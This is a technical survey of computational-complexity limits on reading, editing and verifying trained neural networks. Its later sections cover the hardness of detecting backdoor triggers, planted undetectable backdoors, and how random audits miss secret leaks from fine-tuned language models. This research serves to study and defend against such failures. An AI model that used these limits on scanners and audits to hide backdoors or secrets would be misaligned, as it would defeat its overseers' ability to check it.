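# Computational Complexity Limits on Reading, Editing and Verifying Knowledge Inside Trained Neural Networks

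## Reading, editing and checking a network as computational problems

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large table of numbers, called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the program does well on a body of examples, so no programmer decides what each weight is for. Interpretability research tries to explain what the weights do by examining the inside of the network. Computational complexity theory classifies problems by how quickly the work of solving them grows with their size. Over the past decade, researchers have applied complexity theory to interpretability, asking which questions about a trained network an efficient program can always answer.

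Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) proved in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* that some basic questions about a network are infeasible to answer in general, even with full access to it. A researcher with a network on disk can see every weight, run any input as often as needed and switch off any unit to see what breaks, which is far more than a neuroscientist can do with a brain. The paper collects expressions of optimism about this access from cognitive science and AI, and calls that optimism folklore. Similarly, anyone can read every digit of a 600-digit number, but nobody has published a fast way to find its prime factors on an ordinary computer.

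The phrase "what the network knows" has to go before any theorem can start, because it has no agreed formal meaning. *Defining Knowledge* (2024) describes the use of the word in language-model research as somewhat unclear, and sets out five definitions from philosophy with a formal version of each for language models; on the simplest, knowledge is just true belief. *Are language models rational?* (2024) draws a further line: a person can learn the capital of France from a model because the information sits somewhere in its internal states, without those states being knowledge. Complexity theorists step around all this and study stand-ins that they can define exactly. Three tasks recur, and one small question of each kind looks like this:

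- Reading means extracting information from the weights and the activations (the values the units take on an input). Given a network, an input and a number u, is there a set of at most u units that gives the same output on that input with every other unit removed? Researchers call such a set a circuit.
- Editing means changing weights so that chosen behaviour changes and the rest stays put. Given a network that gives a wrong answer, can a change to at most k weights correct the answer and leave all other answers alone?
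- Checking, or verification, means deciding whether a stated property holds. Given a network and a set of allowed inputs, does any allowed input produce a forbidden output?

A hardness proof for one of these questions applies only to that question, so someone may still find a different proxy for knowledge that is easier to compute and just as useful.

### A network with two units

Most of the theorems concern ReLU networks, named after the "rectified linear unit". Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and replaces a negative result by zero:

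y = max(0, b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ)

The final output is a weighted sum of the last layer of units, sometimes followed by a threshold that turns it into yes or no. A very small example has one input x between 0 and 1 and two units:

h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, 2x − 1), output = h₁ − h₂

At x = 0.25 the units take the values 0.25 and 0, and the output is 0.25. At x = 0.75 they take the values 0.75 and 0.5, and the output is again 0.25. The graph is a tent that rises to 0.5 at the midpoint and falls back to 0 at x = 1.

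The unit h₁ is a sufficient circuit for the input 0.25, where h₂ contributes nothing, but not for 0.75, where h₁ alone would give the wrong output, 0.75. So h₁ is a local circuit for 0.25, meaning one that works for a given input or a finite list of inputs, but not a global circuit, which works for every possible input. A network this small is also easy to check. Its output peaks at 0.5, so no input gives an output above 0.6.

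Editing the network's output at one input also changes its output at nearby inputs. Suppose the output at x = 1 should be 0.5. Changing the output weight on h₂ from −1 to −0.5 achieves this and leaves the outputs for all inputs up to 0.5 unchanged, but it also raises the output at x = 0.75 from 0.25 to 0.5. No choice of weights could change the output at x = 1 alone, because a ReLU network's output is continuous. An exact definition of the editing task must therefore specify the region where behaviour has to stay fixed. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) gives two formal problems of this kind. In "repair", at most k weights may change, and the new network must meet a specification on every input in a region. In "watermark removal", the new network must agree with the old one throughout a region and disagree on at least one listed input outside it. This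 is close to "change this fact and nothing else", except that the new network may have a different structure.

### What "for every" costs

Finding the network's output for one given input takes a single forward pass, which requires about one multiplication per weight.

Checking a property "for every input" by trying each input quickly becomes impractical. A network with 100 yes/no inputs has 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations of input values, about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and a machine that tried a billion a second would need roughly 40 trillion years. A network with 100 units also has 2¹⁰⁰ subsets of units. A question of the form "is there a subset such that for every input ..." combines the two searches, since each candidate subset needs its own check over all the inputs.

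A network can be hard to analyze even if it has only one input. Doubling the output of the tent network and feeding it into a copy of the same network produces a graph with two tents. A chain of L copies produces a graph with 2ᴸ straight pieces, though it still has one input and only two units per layer. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves that deciding whether the output ever reaches zero is NP-complete (a term explained below) for networks with a single input between 0 and 1 and layers only four units wide.

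A huge search space does not prove that a problem is hard, though, and complexity classes separate the easy cases from the hard ones. Suppose a single unit outputs yes when a weighted sum of 100 yes/no inputs passes a threshold, and we want to reverse its output by flipping as few inputs as possible. There are also 2¹⁰⁰ input combinations here, but we can solve the problem by sorting the flips by how far each one moves the sum toward the threshold and making the largest first. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) confirm that this problem is easy for such a unit and prove that it is NP-complete for ReLU networks with hidden layers.

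### The classes

P is the class of yes/no problems that some algorithm solves in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the size of the problem. In this report, an "efficient" algorithm is one that runs within such a bound.

NP is the class of problems whose yes answers have short certificates that an efficient program can check. "Does some allowed input produce this output?" is in NP, and the natural certificate is the input itself. However, an input is a list of real numbers, which might need endless digits. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) gives the standard fix. Every unit is either on (passing its sum along) or off (outputting zero), and once the on/off pattern is fixed, the whole network reduces to linear inequalities. A solvable system of linear inequalities with fractions as coefficients always has a solution in fractions of moderate length, which can serve as the certificate.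 The tent network outputs x when h₂ is off and 1 − x when h₂ is on, so solving two easy linear problems answers any question of this kind. The difficulty in larger networks comes from the number of patterns, which can be up to 2ⁿ for n units.

coNP is the mirror image: here the no answers have short certificates. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, defines checking as deciding whether the output stays at or below a threshold for every input in a box. One bad input refutes safety. A claim of safety covers infinitely many inputs, and no short certificate for it exists in general unless NP and coNP turn out to be the same class. The general form of the task asks whether a network maps one region, bounded by linear inequalities, into another, and according to *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) it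 is coNP-hard even with one hidden layer and one output.

"Hard" and "complete" rest on reductions. A reduction is an efficient translation of one problem into another, so that a fast algorithm for the second would give a fast algorithm for the first. To show that a problem about networks is hard, one translates a known hard problem into it. Soltanalian describes a particularly short case. Given a graph (points joined by lines), can one split the points into two groups so that at least k lines run between the groups? This is NP-complete. Now build a network with one input between 0 and 1 for each point, and two units for each line:

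max(0, xᵢ − xⱼ) and max(0, xⱼ − xᵢ)

The outputs of the two units add up to the distance between xᵢ and xⱼ, and the network's output is the total over all lines. Moving an input to whichever of 0 or 1 gives the larger total never lowers the output, so the largest output occurs with every input at 0 or 1. These values divide the points into two groups, and the output is the number of lines between the groups. For a triangle, the network has six units and its largest output is 2, because no split separates all three pairs. A program that could quickly decide whether the output ever exceeds k − 1 would also quickly solve the graph problem. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP translates into it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP.

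The second level of the polynomial hierarchy, written Sigma-2-P, holds problems of the form "is there an A such that for every B ...". Even a person given the right A cannot quickly confirm it, because confirming it is a coNP problem. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, prove that finding a sufficient circuit of bounded size is NP-complete for one given input and Sigma-2-P-complete for all inputs. Wurm explains that a fixed ReLU network is a compact formula built from additions and comparisons, and that a 1985 theorem of Sontag places any question about such formulas at the level matching its alternation of "there is" and "for every", or lower. This is only an upper bound on the difficulty. Showing that a problem is as hard as the bound allows takes a separate reduction, which nobody has yet found for several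 of Wurm's problems.

Counting problems involve finding how many solutions there are, and their class is #P. One example is counting the ways to fill in the unspecified inputs so that a network outputs yes, which amounts to computing a probability. Counting can be hard when deciding is easy. Barceló and colleagues show that this count is #P-complete even for the single threshold unit above.

Editing brings in the last class because it treats the weights as unknowns, so the network multiplies unknowns by each other and not just by constants. For example, a chain of three units with unknown weights a, b and c computes abc times its input, and the linear inequalities become polynomial ones. The matching class is ∃ℝ, the existential theory of the reals, which is defined by the problem of deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. It contains NP and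 may well be larger. Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow placed training in this class in *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (2021). The certificate is the list of real-valued weights, which is checked by adding up the error on the data. Wurm traces the difficulty to the multiplication of unknowns. For networks whose units only pass on their weighted sums, the usual checking questions are in P when the weights are fixed. If the weights can vary within small tolerances, deciding whether some choice of them produces a forbidden output is ∃ℝ-complete. His proof uses weights that occur in two places in the network, and the case without such sharing is open.

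| Question about a ReLU network | Form | Difficulty | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the output on this input? | none | in P | one forward pass |
| Does some allowed input give this output? | there is an x | NP-complete | Wurm |
| Does every allowed input keep the output in range? | for every x | coNP-complete | Wurm |
| Do some u units suffice for this input? | there is a circuit | NP-complete | Adolfi and colleagues |
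| Do some u units suffice for every input? | there is a circuit, for every x | Sigma-2-P-complete | Adolfi and colleagues |
| Can k changed weights, each from a finite grid, repair the network? | there are weights, for every x | in Sigma-2-P; completeness conjectured | Wurm |

Repair is at least as hard as checking, for a simple reason: with a budget of zero changes, it is checking.

### What a hardness theorem gives you

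A problem can be proved NP-complete, but concluding that no efficient algorithm solves it also requires that P differ from NP, which nearly everyone in the field believes and nobody has proved. Even if P differs from NP, NP-completeness rules out only an algorithm that is fast and correct on every instance. An algorithm that was fast on every network anyone ever trains, and slow only on contrived ones, would be consistent with these theorems.

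Worst-case hardness results do not show that a problem is intractable in practice, and training is the standard example. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar (2026), in *The Mathematics of AI Winters*, discuss Blum and Rivest's 1992 theorem that deciding whether a network with two hidden threshold units can fit a set of labelled examples is NP-complete. As they point out, this does not make every practical instance hard, and people now routinely train far larger networks. The parallel with checking is imperfect because a low error can be enough in training, whereas someone who needs to know that no input triggers a dangerous output must account for every input.

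Adolfi and colleagues argue in their 2025 paper that worst-case analysis is appropriate because researchers know too little about trained networks to assume an easier case. They allow that such networks might have internal structure that makes circuits easy to find, though they think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. They may be right, but their evidence is the mixed record of circuit-finding programs, and the theorems cannot settle whether such structure exists.

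Average-case hardness is a stronger claim than worst-case hardness. It means that efficient algorithms fail on a sizeable share of instances drawn from a specified probability distribution. Nobody has a workable mathematical description of the distribution of networks that training on real data produces, so a theorem about the typical trained network cannot be stated precisely. Soltanalian studies an intermediate case in which an adversary picks a network and random noise then shifts every weight. Exact checking stays hard for some starting networks, but Soltanalian says explicitly that this does not show that typical trained networks are hard to check.

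A planted instance is a problem built around a secret. For example, someone who multiplies two large primes knows the factors of the product, while other people do not. Cryptographers have similarly planted undetectable backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by a special input. Such a construction shows that a person can deliberately make a network that is hard to analyse, whereas a worst-case theorem shows that some such network exists. Wurm notes that neither result implies the other. Whether ordinary trained networks are hard to analyse is a separate question, and for now the evidence has to come mostly from experiments.

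The theorems also differ in what they take for granted. From the weakest assumption to the strongest:

1. P differs from NP. This is enough for every claim that an NP-hard, coNP-hard, Sigma-2-P-hard, #P-hard or ∃ℝ-hard problem has no efficient algorithm.
2. Three strengthenings, each of which implies that P differs from NP. One is that the levels of the polynomial hierarchy are really distinct, which one needs in order to call a Sigma-2-P-complete problem harder than an NP-complete one. Another is the parameterised assumption, FPT ≠ W[1], under which certain problems stay hard even when a chosen quantity such as depth is small. The randomised assumption, that NP is not contained in BPP, excludes efficient algorithms that flip coins and err only rarely; Soltanalian's result depends on it.
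3. Specific cryptographic assumptions, for example that a particular cipher resists every efficient attack. These concern random instances of one named problem. A clever attack on that cipher would sink any theorem that relies on it, and P could still differ from NP.

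## Worst-case proofs about checking a network

Most hardness proofs about checking start from satisfiability. An instance of this problem is a logical formula made of clauses, for example

(a or b) and (not a or not b)

The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. Here, setting a = true and b = false does. The problem is NP-complete even when each clause has at most three literals, where a literal is a variable or its negation. The proofs are reductions that translate any such formula into a network.

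### A network that counts satisfied clauses

Wurm gives a clean version of this translation. His network has one input for each variable, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. The inputs can be any real numbers, though, and the construction has to make sure that in-between values never help. For a variable a with input z, two units represent the literal a and two more represent "not a":

A = 2 max(0, z − ½) − 2 max(0, z − 1)

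A′ = 2 max(0, ½ − z) − 2 max(0, −z)

A is zero until z reaches ½, then rises in a straight line to 1 at z = 1 and stays there. A′ is the mirror image. At most one of them is above zero at a time, and at z = ½ both are zero.

For each clause, the network adds up the values of its literals to get a sum s, and two more units cap that sum at 1:

C = max(0, s) − max(0, s − 1)

The output is the sum of the clause values. For n variables and m clauses, the network has 4n + 2m + 1 units, or 13 for the example formula. At the input (1, 0), the literals "a" and "not b" have value 1 and the other two have value 0. Each clause contains exactly one of the true literals, so each clause has value 1 and the output is 2. At (½, ½), every literal has value 0, so the output is 0.

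| Input (a, b) | a | not a | b | not b | First clause | Second clause | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0.9, 0.2) | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| (½, ½) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Rounding each input to the nearer of 0 and 1, with ½ going to 0, shows that in-between inputs never help. If a clause is false after rounding, all its literals were already zero before rounding, so it added nothing to the output. Every other clause adds at most 1, so the output at any point is at most the number of clauses that the rounded point satisfies.

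The output therefore reaches m if the formula is satisfiable and never exceeds m − 1 if it isn't. For example, adding the clauses (a or not b) and (not a or b) to the formula gives four clauses that no assignment satisfies together, so the matching network's output never exceeds 3. Deciding whether some input gives an output of at least m thus decides whether the formula is satisfiable, and writing down the network takes time proportional to the formula's length.

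Wurm's paper is a preprint from late September 2026. He discloses that he used Anthropic's Claude to propose some of the formal definitions, draft arguments and collect references, and says he checked every proof himself. The argument above is short enough to check by hand.

### From Reluplex to a single hidden layer

Encoding formulas in ReLU networks is an older idea. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) includes a hardness proof of this kind in an appendix, but the paper is about a verifier that tries to avoid going through all the on/off patterns of the units one by one. Katz and colleagues used it to prove several properties of 45 prototype networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with 300 ReLU units. They expected the verifier to perform badly in the worst case but reasonably in practice.

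*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) showed that the problem stays hard for much simpler networks. The expanded version, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), identified and repaired gaps in both halves of the Reluplex proof.

One gap concerns in-between inputs. Katz and colleagues wanted to force every input x to lie within a tiny distance ε of 0 or 1, so they required

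max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε)

to lie between 0 and ε. But at x = ½ both terms are zero, which is inside the permitted range, and in fact every x from 0 to 1 passes. This does real damage to the proof. A literal in their network simply has the value x or 1 − x, so when both inputs are ½, all four of the contradictory clauses above add up to 1 and count as satisfied. Sälzer and Lange replace the test with one that requires the distance between x and ½ to be exactly ½, which is true only at 0 and 1.

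The other gap is in the proof that the problem belongs to NP. Katz and colleagues used the input itself as the certificate, without showing that a suitable input with a moderate number of digits exists. Sälzer and Lange fix this by using the certificate described earlier, the list of active units, which leaves only a linear program (a system of linear inequalities) to solve. If the number of ReLU units stays below a fixed bound, one can therefore try every on/off pattern, and checking is efficient no matter how many inputs the network has.

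Their hardness proof for a single hidden layer combines the two requirements in one output:

(sum over variables of |xᵢ − ½|) − (sum over clauses of max(0, 1 − s))

Here s is again the sum of the clause's literals, now with the values x and 1 − x. For inputs between 0 and 1, the first part is at most n/2, and it reaches n/2 only when every input is 0 or 1. The second part subtracts something for each unsatisfied clause. The output therefore equals n/2 for some input exactly when the formula is satisfiable. The network has 2n + m ReLU units in one layer. With more layers, the problem stays hard even if every weight and constant must be zero, a single negative number or a single positive number, whatever those two numbers are.

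Sälzer and Lange remark that practical networks easily meet these requirements. Such networks do have the components the proof uses, but for the hardness result to apply to a trained network, its weights would also have to happen to encode a difficult formula, and the theorem gives no reason to expect that.

The certificate argument turns out to be one case of Sontag's much more general theorem, from *Real addition and the polynomial hierarchy* (1985). To apply the theorem, one writes the network as a formula. A unit with incoming sum s and output y becomes

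(s ≥ 0 and y = s) or (s ≤ 0 and y = 0)

Joining these formulas for all the units gives a description of the whole network, with a length proportional to the network's size. The values of the internal units become extra unknowns, but they don't add a switch between "there is" and "for every", because the inputs determine them. The wording of a question therefore usually gives an upper bound on its difficulty.

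### Other properties with the same difficulty

A small addition to the clause-counting network yields several more theorems. Feed the count into one further unit:

g = max(0, count − (m − 1))

If the formula is unsatisfiable, g is zero for every input. If it is satisfiable, g reaches 1 at a satisfying assignment and is 0 at the point where all inputs are ½. Wurm uses g to give short proofs that the following questions are coNP-complete for ReLU networks, some of which were already known to be:

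- Do two networks compute the same function? Compare g with a network that always outputs zero. They agree everywhere exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable.
- Is the output independent of a secret part of the input? If the whole input is secret, this asks whether the network is constant, and g is constant exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable.
- Is the output monotone in a chosen input, so that raising that input never lowers the output? Add an input t between 0 and 1 and output max(0, g − t). When g is always zero, so is this output. When g can be positive, raising t lowers the output.

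A lender may have to guarantee monotonicity, meaning that a risk score never falls when a risk factor rises. Wurm also shows that checking a fairness condition, that switching a protected attribute never changes the classification, is coNP-complete.

These problems also translate back into standard checking problems. To test independence from a secret, one makes two copies of the network, gives them the same public inputs and separate secret inputs, and uses an unmodified equivalence checker to check whether the copies always agree. Wurm warns, however, that exact independence is the wrong requirement for a trained model. If the secret correlates with anything in the training data, the model will almost certainly fail the test, often by an amount too small to matter. A more useful requirement is that for every input from one group, some input from the other group gives nearly the same output,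 and vice versa. This adds a second quantifier, which puts the problem one level up, although nobody has proved that it is complete for that level.

Wurm's result on model inversion concerns attacks that reconstruct an input from the network's output. He asks whether all allowed inputs whose outputs fall in a given region lie within some small distance of each other. If they do, seeing such an output nearly reveals the input. To prove that this is hard to decide, he adds an input t between 0 and 1 that the network ignores. If any input x reaches the region, then x with t = 0 and x with t = 1 both reach it, and they are a distance of 1 apart, so the condition fails. If no input reaches the region, the condition holds trivially. The proof therefore shows only that it is hard to tell whether the output can occur at all. An attacker who has observed an output already knows that it can occur,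 and the difficulty of that case is open.

Extracted rules are closer to what an interpretability researcher would want. A rule here is a statement such as "if the first input is above 3 and the second is below 5, then the output is at least 1", and researchers have spent some thirty years writing algorithms that pull such rules out of networks. These algorithms often use heuristics, so someone has to check whether the rules are actually true of the network. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, considers four kinds:

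- rules built from ranges of single inputs and outputs
- rules built from general linear inequalities
- "M-of-N" rules, whose condition is that a certain number of listed statements hold
- monotonicity rules

Checking a rule of any of these kinds is coNP-complete for ReLU networks. For the first three kinds, it is also coNP-hard to decide whether a set of rules is free of contradictions, and whether the set determines the output for every input.

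The same paper contains a negative result that doesn't depend on computing time. If a finite set of rules of the first three kinds determines a ReLU network's function completely, so that no ReLU network with a different function obeys them all, then the function is constant. The condition of such a rule concerns only the input and the conclusion concerns only the output, so no rule can express a relation such as "the output is twice the input". The proof takes a box of inputs where the network's output varies but each rule's condition either holds throughout or fails throughout. Slightly shifting the inputs inside that box gives a different function, but its outputs there all occurred in the box before, so every rule still holds. Rules of these kinds can therefore describe a non-constant network correctly, but not completely.

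### Deciding whether a trigger exists

A backdoored network behaves normally unless its input carries a trigger. The classic example is a small patch of pixels that makes an image classifier give one particular answer regardless of the rest of the image. Wurm turns the search for triggers into a decision problem. Given the position of the patch, a finite list of values that each pixel in it may take, and a target class, the problem is to decide whether the patch can be filled in so that the network assigns every allowed input carrying it to the target class. He calls the trigger "quantised" because its values come from a finite list, like pixel values in a digital image.

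This problem is Sigma-2-P-complete, and the proof uses the clause-counting network again. It reduces from a standard Sigma-2-P-complete problem: given a formula whose variables are split into two groups, u and v, decide whether some setting of u makes it impossible for v to satisfy all the clauses. The patch covers the inputs for u, with 0 and 1 as the permitted values, and the inputs for v are left free. The network has two outputs, the clause count and the constant m − ½, and the larger one decides the class. The constant is larger whenever the count is below m − ½, so a trigger for its class is a setting of u that prevents v from satisfying every clause.

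Deciding whether a trigger exists is complete for Sigma-2-P, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, which limits how much an ordinary verifier can help. Such a verifier checks whether every input in some region receives the same class, which is a coNP question. If a polynomial-time program could always determine whether a trigger exists by using these checks, every problem in Sigma-2-P could be solved in polynomial time with answers to NP questions, and the hierarchy would collapse to P^NP. Most complexity theorists think this doesn't happen. If they are right, no backdoor scanner that works this way can give the correct answer for every network.

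The theorem requires the patch to grow with the problem. Trying every possible patch takes one check per patch, which is only 256 checks for a single pixel with 256 levels but 256⁹, or nearly 5 × 10²¹, for nine such pixels. The definition also requires the trigger to work on every allowed input, which real attacks don't need, so it excludes a backdoor that works on 98% of images.

The proof fails if the patch can take any real values, as the two-clause formula from the start of this section shows. Let the patch cover a and leave b free. With a = 1, setting b = 0 satisfies both clauses, and with a = 0, setting b = 1 does, so neither 0 nor 1 is a trigger. But at a = ½ both of a's literals are zero, so the count is the value of "b" plus the value of "not b", which never exceeds 1. That is below 1.5, so a = ½ is a trigger, even though it corresponds to no setting of the variable. The answer for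 the network therefore no longer matches the answer for the formula, and the hardness doesn't carry over.

Whether the real-valued problem is also complete for the second level is open. It is in Sigma-2-P by Sontag's theorem, and it is at least as hard as ordinary checking because the patch may be empty.

Some detection tools search for triggers by gradient descent, which treats pixel values as continuous. Wurm suggests this could explain why such tools sometimes report triggers that nobody planted. His guess is reasonable, but he supports it only with a toy formula and ran no experiments on trained networks.

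### Showing a leak and certifying that there is none

Language models can memorise parts of their training data, including information that a developer wants to keep private. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses Versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, study what it takes to establish that a model never reveals a given secret. They fix a set of allowed prompts, a way of generating text, and an efficient program, called the "judge", that decides whether an output counts as a leak. The judge can undo simple encodings before searching for the secret.

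Anyone can confirm that a given prompt leaks a secret by running the model on it, using a record of the model's random choices if it makes any. Deciding whether such a prompt exists is NP-complete. Certifying that no prompt leaks the secret is coNP-complete when the model generates text deterministically, so non-leakage has no short certificate in general unless NP equals coNP. Feng and Stiller prove hardness by building a model that outputs the secret exactly when the prompt encodes a satisfying assignment for a formula.

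Random sampling makes certification harder. Suppose every prompt must leak with probability at most 1%. Checking even one prompt may require counting how many of the possible random choices lead to a leak, and certification has to cover every prompt. Feng and Stiller prove that this problem is complete for the class coNP^PP, for any fixed rational cutoff strictly between 0 and 1. The extra difficulty comes from random choices that feed into later computation. If the only randomness is one final draw from a table of probabilities the model has already computed, the leak probability for a prompt is a simple sum and certification drops back to coNP.

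They also measured how much an ordinary audit misses. They planted made-up 16-character secrets in two open-weight language models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, and trained the models to refuse requests for them. They ran all 4,096 prompts from a fixed template for each of 48 combinations of a secret and a trained model. When they ran the prompts one at a time, 30 of the combinations leaked on at least one prompt. On average, an auditor who picked 256 of the 4,096 prompts at random would find no leak in 41% of those 30. If only one prompt leaks, the auditor needs to try 3,892 prompts for a 95% chance of finding it.

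Running the prompts in batches of eight rather than one at a time also changed the verdict for one of the 48 combinations, because its only leaking prompt did not leak when run alone.

Feng and Stiller say that their experiments, which use a domain small enough to search completely, don't test the complexity theorems. The experiments do show that a clean result from a limited search is weak evidence, even for ordinary fine-tuned models. Even a full certificate would not show what the weights contain. The judge checks only outputs, so a model could pass on every allowed prompt while storing the secret, and a model that merely repeats a secret from the prompt would fail. Like Wurm, Feng and Stiller disclose help from AI tools, which in their case included help developing and reviewing proofs.

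### Transformers

Language models are transformers, which, unlike the plain networks above, use attention. An attention head takes a weighted average of values from different positions in the text, with weights that depend on the text. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies the basic checking question for transformer encoders, which is whether a given encoder accepts any input. An encoder processes a whole text at once, whereas a decoder produces text piece by piece and feeds each piece back in.

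They leave decoders out because encoder-decoder models are so expressive that nearly all such questions become undecidable, meaning that no algorithm, however slow, answers all of them correctly. Any hardness result for encoders still applies to the combined models, which contain encoders as a special case. Undecidability applies to an idealised model, however. A deployed system has limits on prompt length, output length and numerical precision, so it has finitely many possible prompts, and in principle one could try them all. Transformer encoders also have no single agreed mathematical definition, so each theorem depends on the definition it uses.

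Feng and Stiller find a boundary between easy and hard cases for simplified attention models that choose between two outputs. With one attention head that looks at the whole text, the choice depends on whether

β + A/B

is positive, where β is a constant and A and B each add up one contribution per position, with B always positive. Multiplying through by B gives A + βB, which is also a sum with one term per position. One can then find the worst prompt efficiently by choosing the worst token position by position. This still works if earlier layers mix information only within short stretches of text.

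With two heads, the condition involves two fractions with different denominators, and clearing the denominators multiplies contributions from different positions together. The positions can no longer be handled separately, and exact certification becomes coNP-complete. This hard case can depend on extremely small differences between the two outputs' scores. Exact certification is also coNP-complete for two layers of whole-text attention with one head each, where the differences are not so small. That proof encodes the problem of splitting a graph's points into two groups, a problem Soltanalian used for ReLU networks.

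The easy case requires exact arithmetic in the final average and no processing after it. The hard two-layer construction leaves out the feed-forward and normalisation layers that real transformers have. The efficient algorithm doesn't apply to production models because they have many heads and layers, but the theorem doesn't show that their trained weights resemble the hard construction.

Another of Feng and Stiller's constructions keeps the transformer fixed and puts the formula at the start of the prompt. The attacker can't change the formula but supplies the rest of the prompt, which spells out an assignment. The model works through the clauses step by step and emits a "leak" token exactly when the assignment satisfies them all. Even with fixed weights, certifying that no continuation causes a leak is coNP-complete. The construction uses an idealised form of attention, but the model only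 has to be able to evaluate a formula reliably over a long enough stretch of generated text.

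## Worst-case proofs about finding circuits and explanations

Verification starts from a property that is already written down, whereas explaining a network requires searching for a small set of input features or internal units that comes with a guarantee. The set must be small because a list of every feature or unit explains nothing. The difficulty of the search depends on whether the set consists of input features or internal units, and on whether the guarantee covers one input or all inputs.

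### Explaining one decision by its inputs

Barceló and colleagues study models whose inputs and output are all yes or no. As a made-up example, take a lender that gives 3 points for a steady job, 2 for owning a home, 2 for savings and 1 for a clean credit record, and approves anyone with at least 4 points. This model is a perceptron, a single threshold unit with no hidden layers. About an applicant who has all four, and so 8 points, one could ask:

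- What is the smallest change that would reverse the decision? Losing both the job and the home leaves 3 points, and no single loss is enough.
- What is the smallest set of facts that guarantees the decision, whatever the other facts are? The job and the home will do, with 5 points between them. Barceló and colleagues call a set with this guarantee a sufficient reason.
- If we know only some of the facts, how many ways of filling in the rest lead to approval? With only the job known, 7 of the 8 ways do.

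For a perceptron, the sorting method described earlier answers both the first and second questions. Barceló and colleagues ask the same questions about multilayer perceptrons (here, ReLU networks with hidden layers and a yes/no output) and free binary decision diagrams. These diagrams are flowcharts of yes/no questions in which no question appears twice on any path. Decision trees are a special case.

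| Question about one input | Perceptron | Free decision diagram | Multilayer perceptron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can at most k changes reverse the output? | in P | in P | NP-complete |
| Is this set a sufficient reason? | in P | in P | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k inputs? | in P | NP-complete | Sigma-2-P-complete |
| How many completions give a yes? | #P-complete | in P | #P-complete |

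Much of the last column follows because ReLU units can imitate logic gates. On inputs of 0 and 1, max(0, 1 − x) computes "not x", and max(0, x₁ + … + xₙ − (n − 1)) computes "and", since it is 1 only when all n inputs are 1. Any Boolean circuit therefore translates into a network of similar size, so a question that is hard for Boolean circuits is also hard for networks.

The NP-complete entry for decision diagrams is more surprising, because it holds even for decision trees, which are often regarded as the standard example of a readable model. An input's path through a tree always gives a sufficient reason, but a smaller one may exist. For example, a tree might first check for a job and then, on both branches, check for savings, leading to approval exactly when there are some. Every path mentions both facts, though savings alone settle the decision. This is easy to see in a tree with three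 checks, but no efficient algorithm can find the smallest reason in general unless P equals NP.

Barceló and colleagues propose calling one class of models more interpretable than another, with respect to a given question, if the question falls in a lower complexity class for the first. By this definition, networks are less interpretable than decision diagrams on all the questions in the table. Perceptrons are more interpretable than diagrams on one question and less interpretable on another. They don't claim that this is the right definition of interpretability, and it has the odd consequence that a diagram with a billion nodes counts as interpretable, because efficiency is relative to the size of the model.

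Counting completions is the only one of these problems that is hard for perceptrons, and it is much less hard for them than for networks with hidden layers. It is hard for perceptrons only if the weights can be very large numbers. If the weights are whole numbers of moderate size, a standard table-filling method counts the completions exactly. Even with large weights, an efficient algorithm can approximate the count to any desired accuracy. Barceló and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, neither limiting the size of the weights nor accepting an approximate count makes the problem tractable for networks with hidden layers.

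Most of these proofs need only a few layers, so we can't tell from the ordinary complexity classes whether deeper networks are harder to explain. Barceló and colleagues use a finer hierarchy of classes. Assuming that its levels are distinct, they prove that finding the smallest change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6, if the weights have few digits. Adolfi and colleagues later showed that the search for sufficient reasons is NP-hard even with one hidden layer.

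A sufficient reason has to hold for every completion, which is often stricter than necessary. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2021), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions*, study a probabilistic version, in which a chosen share of the completions must agree. If 85% is enough, the steady job alone explains the loan. The reasons get shorter, but a single bad completion no longer refutes a proposed reason. Checking one requires comparing the number of good completions with a threshold, and counting is what made the last row of the table hard. The problem is in NP^PP because one can guess a reason and then check it with a counting program. NP^PP is the "there is" counterpart of coNP^PP, the class in which Feng and Stiller placed certification for randomly sampled text.

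### Reasons that cover every input

The lender's regulator might want to know which facts the model uses at all. A global sufficient reason is a set of inputs whose values determine the output for every applicant. In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) prove that finding a smallest such set is coNP-hard even for a perceptron, although the local version, which explains a single decision, only requires sorting.

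In a simple version of the argument, a perceptron has four inputs, worth 3, 5, 8 and ½ points, and a pass mark of 11½. The half-point input can change the output only if some of the other inputs add up to exactly 11, as 3 and 8 do. If the pass mark is 9½, it never changes the output, because no selection from 3, 5 and 8 adds up to 9. Deciding whether some selection from a long list of large numbers adds up to a given total is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete. Showing that the half-point input is irrelevant means showing that no selection of the other inputs adds up to half a point less than the pass mark.

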